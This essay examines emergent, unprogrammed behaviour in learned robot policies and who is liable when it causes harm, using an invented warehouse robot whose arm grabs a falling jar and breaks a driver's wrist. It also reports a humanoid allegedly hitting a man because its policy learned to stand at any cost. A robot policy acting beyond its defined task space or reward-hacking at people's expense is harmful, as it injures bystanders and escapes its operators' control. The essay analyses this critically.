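For damage to goods, the warehouse can compare the benefit and harm in money. Suppose 40 orders in every 1,000 suffer a disturbance that would normally require the worker's help. By improvising, the robot rescues 30 of them, and each rescue saves $2 of her time. It also breaks one item that would otherwise have survived. The gain per 1,000 orders is

$$G=br-ck,$$

where $b$ is the value of a rescue, $r$ the number of rescues, $c$ the cost of a broken item and $k$ the number broken. If the item costs $50, the gain is $2\times30-50=10$ dollars. If it costs $500, the result is $60-500=-440$, a loss of $440. The behaviour breaks even at $60.

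The $10 gain is also much less certain than it looks. By an extension of the $3/n$ rule, one breakage in 1,000 orders is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7 per 1,000. At that rate, the warehouse would lose $175 even on the $50 items. It would need more trials to count on the gain, but the loss on the $500 items is large enough to act on at once.

The warehouse must not use this sum for injuries to people, because enough small gains would outweigh an injury, just as extra parcels could when the robot earned points for them. Over 100,000 orders, the warehouse would gain $1,000 after paying for broken $50 items. If the shaking also bruised somebody's hand once during those orders, and the warehouse counted the bruise as an $800 cost, the sum would still show a $200 gain from keeping the behaviour.

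A test of 1,000 orders would also probably include no injuries, so the warehouse would have to guess the most important term in the calculation. If the robot can shake parcels only by breaking a limit that protects people, the warehouse has to stop it from shaking, whatever the rescues are worth. The warehouse should do the calculation only for behaviours that stay within those limits.

### Keeping, bounding, steering or training out

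If a behaviour passes both specifications and its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks, the warehouse can keep it, but should then add it to the specification and the regular tests. Nobody deliberately taught the robot to shake parcels, so a policy update could unintentionally change how hard it shakes them or remove the behaviour.

Bounding the behaviour means allowing it only under certain conditions. The safety filter can limit how fast and how far the arm shakes, and the reasoning model can block shaking when the order includes a jar. Bounding suits behaviours that are useful in most cases and harmful in a few cases that the robot can reliably recognise.

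Steering changes the instructions given to the policy but leaves the policy itself unchanged. With π0.7, developers could label recorded segments that contain shaking as mistakes during training, then use the prompt to request work without mistakes. Physical Intelligence has some evidence that instructions can overcome a habit. In its data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. π0.7 followed instructions to do the reverse much better than the company's earlier models did. In a second test, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, the model needed generated pictures of the goal as well as words. A prompt is quick to change, but the model may not follow it, so the warehouse shouldn't rely on one to prevent serious harm.

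The developers can also train the behaviour out, for example by marking every attempt with a shake as a failure. This remedy lasts longest, but it can also remove useful recoveries. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) took a policy trained on 117 simulated tasks and trained it further on a new one. The policy improved at the new task but got progressively worse at 20 of the old ones. This is indirect evidence, because the experiment added a skill instead of removing a habit. Still, this result and Generalist's observation that lightly trained models improvise more are good reasons to expect side effects.

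The next table continues the invented example under the assumptions that the broken item was a jar, that five of the 30 rescues involved parcels with jars, and that retraining removes the shaking along with some other recoveries.

| Response | Rescues per 1,000 orders | Items broken | Result if an item costs $50 | Result if an item costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shaking | 30 | 1 | +$10 | −$440 |
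| Forbid shaking when there is a jar | 25 | 0 | +$50 | +$50 |
| Train the shaking out | 12 | 0 | +$24 | +$24 |
| Always stop and call the worker | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Forbidding the shake only for parcels that hold jars works best at either price, because nearly all the benefit comes from parcels that can't break. But this requires the robot to detect which parcels hold jars. If its camera often missed them, training the robot not to shake any parcel would be safer, despite the lost rescues.

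Whichever response the warehouse chooses, it should then repeat the whole set of disturbances. Testing only the jammed jar would show that the shaking had stopped, but not whether the robot had also stopped picking up dropped sleeves or had started freeing jars by banging the parcel on the bench.

### How much a robot should improvise

Generalist argues that robots need to improvise because real workplaces are unpredictable. Nobody can demonstrate every way a washer might slip, and a robot that could only repeat its demonstrations would need a person's help with every case it hadn't been shown. Copying can also be the wrong approach on a different machine. When π0.7 folded shirts with the industrial arms, it gripped the cloth from directly above, although the operators of the smaller training robot usually tilted the gripper. Physical Intelligence says the vertical grip suited the larger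 arms better, but a rule requiring the robot to move as its teachers did would have prohibited it.

However, people can work more safely beside a robot when they know what it will do next. The worker at the packing bench learns where the arms usually go and puts her hands elsewhere. If the robot reaches for a falling jar, it may move fast and in a direction she has never seen, just as she reaches for it too. Improvisation is also less reliable than practised work. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot.

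Predictability matters more than improvisation where the arm could reach a person, but seldom elsewhere. The robot can still improvise near a worker, as long as she knows that the arm will stay behind the bench edge and under a certain speed. It can try several grips on the washer without breaking either rule, and she doesn't need to predict which fingers will hold it.

The consequences of a failed attempt should also affect how much freedom the robot gets. If it fails to regrasp a washer, the washer ends up on the bench and the robot can try again. A failed catch may send a jar towards somebody's feet, and the robot has no time to check who is there. The packing robot should not try to catch a falling jar until staged trials show that it can catch things without endangering anyone.

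## Who answers when learned behaviour causes harm

Suppose the warehouse lets the packing robot try to catch falling jars before anyone has shown that it can do so safely. In June 2027 a jar slips from the right gripper, and the left arm reaches quickly past the edge of the bench to catch it. The arm misses the jar and hits a delivery driver, breaking his wrist and his phone. Someone will have to pay for the injury, even though the grab was never programmed or demonstrated.

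In this invented case, several companies contributed to the accident. The robot started work at the warehouse in Germany in February. In April the model developer sent an update that made the policy much more likely to reach for falling objects. The integrator, the company that assembled and sold the packing system, approved the update after 60 staged trials. The arm reached for the jar in nine trials, but the safety filter kept the arm behind the bench edge every time. A week before the accident, the warehouse owner replaced the bench with a narrower one. Nobody changed the edge position stored in the filter, so the arm could reach 20 centimetres into the aisle.

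### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | Its part in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, rewards and updates to the policy | Its update made the robot grab at falling jars |
| Robot maker | The arms, motors and built-in speed limits | The arm could move fast enough to break a wrist |
| Integrator | The choice of parts, the safety filter and the tests | It saw the grabs and relied on the filter to contain them |
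| Warehouse owner, as operator | The bench, the aisle and when the robot runs | It changed the bench without having the filter checked |
| Shop A, as user | The specification for its own orders | It asked for speed and never mentioned catching |

Each company can plausibly blame another. The developer can say the filter should have stopped the arm, and the integrator can say the filter would have stopped it on the original bench. Shop A has the weakest connection to the injury, because it couldn't choose how the arm moved. The driver controlled nothing listed in the table, and he can't know which company's mistake mattered most.

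### A claim without proof of carelessness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. The person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still cover older robots, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

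According to the preamble of the Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection could also be defective. If a robot maker builds in a policy that volunteers published free of charge, the robot maker can be liable for the policy's defects, but the volunteers are not.

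The driver would probably pursue the integrator first, as the manufacturer that sold the complete packing system. He could also claim against the model developer if a defect in the policy made the whole system defective. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, its EU importer or authorised representative is also liable.

The owner is normally outside these rules, but it would count as a manufacturer if it had built the system for its own use or substantially modified it without the integrator's consent. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set in safety law. Where there is no such threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. Changing to a narrower bench probably doesn't meet that test, but retraining the policy for a new job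 might. The driver could still sue the owner for carelessness under ordinary national law.

Under the directive, he can recover the cost of his injury and of the phone, even if he used the phone partly for work. The shop can't claim under the directive for the jar or the late parcels, because only people can claim and the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

The owner's mistake with the bench doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the driver, and no contract between the companies can limit the driver's claim. If both the integrator and the developer are liable, he can recover the full amount from either, and they then have to divide it between themselves. A small software company can have the manufacturer agree in advance not to reclaim any of the money from it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product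 Liability Rules*, note that Germany's draft law left out the provision on such agreements because contract law already allowed them.

### Whether an unplanned grab is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. The packing policy doesn't learn between updates, but the developer's April replacement introduced a new behaviour. Even if the grab had been in the policy from the start, the driver could argue that someone walking past a packing bench is entitled to expect the robot not to hit him. The preamble supports this argument, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour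 causes.

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. The integrator approved the April update, so it can't avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe in February. If the developer releases a gentler policy in July, that alone won't prove that the April one was defective.

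The defence most relevant to emergent behaviour is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The company has to prove that discovery was impossible given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", rather than its own knowledge, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control.

Developers can often discover emergent behaviours they didn't plan. The integrator saw the grab in nine of 60 trials. Even without those trials, it would have struggled to call the behaviour undiscoverable, because in 2026 Generalist had publicly described robots reaching for falling objects. The defence would be stronger for a movement that appeared once in a million orders, under conditions nobody had thought to test. The company would still have to show that the limits of knowledge, rather than a small testing budget, prevented it from discovering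 the movement.

Countries may also restrict this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. The defence could therefore be available for a robot in Germany but not for the same robot in Finland.

### Getting evidence from the companies

The driver can't inspect the policy, and its numbers would mean little to him if he could. He first has to show the court that his claim is plausible, for example with video of the arm leaving the bench. The court must then order the company he is suing to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while the parties use that evidence.

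If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the driver shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The parties would probably argue over whether the grab was an obvious malfunction. The driver would say that a packing robot should not swing into an aisle, and the developer would reply that every part worked and the robot was reaching to save a jar. The driver can also use another rule if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. He then needs to show only that a defect, or its connection with his injury, is likely, and the court must presume whichever he couldn't prove. Without this rule, a company could benefit in court from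 using a policy that nobody can explain.

German courts will be able to order disclosure from companies that the driver isn't suing, such as the model developer. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the courts can also appoint an expert to examine source code or training data without showing it to the other side at first. An outside company that refuses may face penalties, but the court won't presume a defect because of the refusal.

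### Which countries have passed the law

The directive applies to the driver only through national law, which EU countries have to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts and seven at an early stage. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, which brings the total to at least four.

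Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that many of the others will miss the deadline. It still lists Lithuania as unfinished, although Reed Smith reports that its parliament adopted the law in June. If the accident happened in a country that missed the deadline, the driver would probably have to rely on its older rules, which may give him much less access to the companies' records.

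The United Kingdom has not adopted the directive, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI systems. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that a final report should follow in late 2027.

### Safety rules that apply before an accident

Safety law affects the driver's case because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), as adopted, applies from January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess machinery whose safety functions depend on self-evolving behaviour produced by machine learning. A learned detector that stops the arm when someone enters the aisle could need this assessment. The policy that folds shirts would not need it just because it was learned,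 since folding isn't a safety function.

The regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. A grab into the aisle would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. It is less clear whether a policy that changes only when its developer updates it counts as self-evolving, so the integrator should settle this with the assessor before selling the system.

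The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), by the law firm Foley Hoag, reports that amendments in June 2026 delayed some of them to December 2027 or August 2028. The driver's accident happens before either date, so he couldn't use a breach of the delayed duties to show a defect. The delay doesn't affect the general test, which is whether the product was as safe as he was entitled to expect.

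### Three American theories of defect

In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law. An injured person can usually argue that a product had a design defect, a manufacturing defect or inadequate warnings. All three arguments predate learned policies, and each is awkward to apply when a learned policy causes the harm.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in one unit. If a badly wired sensor had registered the aisle as empty, the driver would have a familiar case. But the April policy is the same on every robot that received it, and no document describes exactly how the policy was supposed to make the robot move, so it is hard to show that this robot departed from its design.

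In a design defect claim, the injured person accepts that the company built the product as intended but argues that the design itself was defective. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but few consumers have a settled expectation of how a packing robot reacts to a falling jar. Other courts ask whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, given a feasible and safer alternative. If catching saves 20 jars a year, worth $50 each, a correct boundary in the filter would have prevented the injury for at most $1,000 a year in broken jars. The driver can therefore make a strong argument without explaining how the policy learned to grab.

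In the Mondaq commentary, the lawyer raises the harder question of what "design" an injured person can challenge if a robot's neural network keeps rewriting itself after purchase. This would be a serious difficulty for a robot that learns continuously in someone's home, but much less of one for the packing robot. Its policy stays fixed between updates, so an expert could load the April version and repeat the trials.

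The driver could claim failure to warn even if the engineering had no flaw, but would have to show that the company knew or should have known of the risk and didn't communicate it properly. The integrator knew about the nine grabs, so it should have told the warehouse that only the filter's stored edge kept the arm out of the aisle. A warning in the manual might have prompted the owner to have the filter checked, but it wouldn't have reached the driver. If nobody has seen a behaviour yet, a company can only warn vaguely that the robot may do something unexpected, which doesn't help people decide where to stand.

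### Software and robot services as products

American law has traditionally allowed people injured by a defective product to hold the manufacturer liable without proving negligence, but has required that proof from people injured by a service. Many robot companies now install a machine at a customer's site and charge for its use, monitoring and updates. The law firm Foley Hoag writes that courts are increasingly willing to apply product liability rules to software and AI-driven systems.

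The recent examples come from outside factory and home robotics. In August 2025, a Miami jury returned a $329 million verdict over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Of that, $200 million was punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victims' losses. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, so Tesla's share was about $243 million. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta liable for $6 million because of the design of its algorithm. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after a software fault made them ignore road closure signs.

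These events show that companies can face large costs for how software behaves, but they are weak evidence of how a court would treat the packing robot. Appeals can change jury verdicts, and the Waymo recall wasn't a court ruling. None of the three events tested whether a company is liable for a movement that a robot arm improvised.

### A safety engineer's lawsuit

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. He says the company fired him in September, days after what his lawyers, quoted in OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, call his "most direct and documented safety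 complaints". *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel had told executives the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute. The case concerns his dismissal and the strength of the robots, and it doesn't allege that a learned behaviour injured anyone. It could still matter if a Figure robot later injured someone, because that person's lawyers would want to see every written warning he gave and how the company responded.

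### The robot that kicked a child

A video that spread in June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid kicking a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites Shanghai Daily's report that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother said staff were slow to react.

The kick was probably part of the show. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, a report for the Asia Business Daily, says that organisers program moves into humanoids for such events, and that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. A learned controller may have kept the robot balanced as it kicked, but the news reports don't establish this. Whatever produced the movement, the show's organisers controlled how close the audience could stand, and a barrier would have protected the boy.

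An earlier injury has a stronger but unproven connection with learning. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that another G1 lost its balance in front of an audience and hit a man in the face as it fell. A social media post reproduced in the article says instead that the robot kicked him while trying to get up, because its policy had learned to do whatever it took to stand. That would be a familiar failure of training, with a reward for standing and no penalty for hitting anyone. But one post can't establish it, and the two accounts disagree about when the blow happened. The robot's log could show whether it hit him during the fall or while trying to stand.

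### Records that can settle a dispute

| Record | What it could show about the driver's accident |
|---|---|
| Specification | Whether anyone had allowed the arm past the bench edge or asked it to catch things |
| Policy version and update history | That the grabbing increased in April, and who approved the update |
| Test results | Nine grabs in 60 trials, all on the old bench |
| Filter log | The movement that the policy requested, and the edge that the filter was using |
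| Interventions and near misses | Whether the worker had already stopped similar grabs |
| Known behaviours left in place | Who decided to keep the grab, for what reason and under what conditions |

The filter log is probably the most useful record for dividing the cost between the companies. If it shows the old bench edge, the owner may be responsible, depending on whether the integrator had told it to report changes. If it shows the correct edge and the arm crossed it anyway, the integrator's filter failed. Without the log, both explanations would fit the video.

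These records have to last long enough to be used in a lawsuit. The driver has three years to sue, starting when he knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A system that deletes its sensor data after 30 days could easily lose the evidence. Foley Hoag advises companies to decide how long to keep sensor and model data before an accident happens, and to include rights of access to that data in their contracts. Those rights matter at the packing bench, where the integrator may hold the filter log while the developer holds the policy's outputs.

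In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Eide and Holt propose a permit that covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. An injury or near miss would suspend it automatically. The permit would have been useful at the warehouse if the owner had been required to renew it after changing the bench.

Eide and Holt's example of the evidence a robot needs for a full permit is weaker. It requires at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, so a robot could qualify with one intervention in 400 hours. By the same method used for trials with one failure, its true rate could be as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds lack experimental support.

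### The case against writing hazards down

Some managers will reasonably worry that a list of known hazards could help anyone who sues them. The integrator's report of nine grabs would help the driver show that the company knew about the risk, which in the United States could support a claim for failure to warn and perhaps punitive damages. In Europe, a court could order the company to hand over the report. Sending it through in-house lawyers may not keep it private, since many EU countries don't protect communications with them from disclosure, according to Reed Smith.

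A company that never recorded the grabs would also have nothing to disclose, so the presumption against companies that refuse to disclose might not apply. The disclosure rules alone don't give companies an incentive to keep good records.

But not knowing about a danger is a poor defence under either system. The European rules don't require the driver to prove that the company knew anything, and the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what anyone could have found out. For a failure-to-warn claim in the United States, it is enough that the company should have known of the danger. A company without records would also struggle to prove that it had tested the robot properly, compared safer designs or fixed the problems it found. Foley Hoag says records made at the time are critical to defending a design defect claim.

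The larger benefit comes from preventing accidents. Suppose that documenting a hazard multiplies the cost of each later claim by $m$, but that acting on the record leaves only a share $q$ of the accidents. The expected cost of claims falls if

$$mq<1.$$

If the record triples the cost of a claim and the company then prevents nine accidents in ten, the expected cost falls to $3\times0.1=0.3$ of what it was. If the company files the report and does nothing, $q$ is 1 and the expected cost triples. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefit of sparing people disabling wrist injuries, which would be reason enough to fix the hazard even if the company saved no money.

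The managers are therefore right to fear a list of hazards that nobody acts on. For each entry, the integrator should record either what it changed or who accepted the remaining risk and why, along with the conditions the decision depends on. It would then have had to write next to the nine grabs that the filter was safe only with the original bench, and the owner could have had the edge checked before the new bench went into use.
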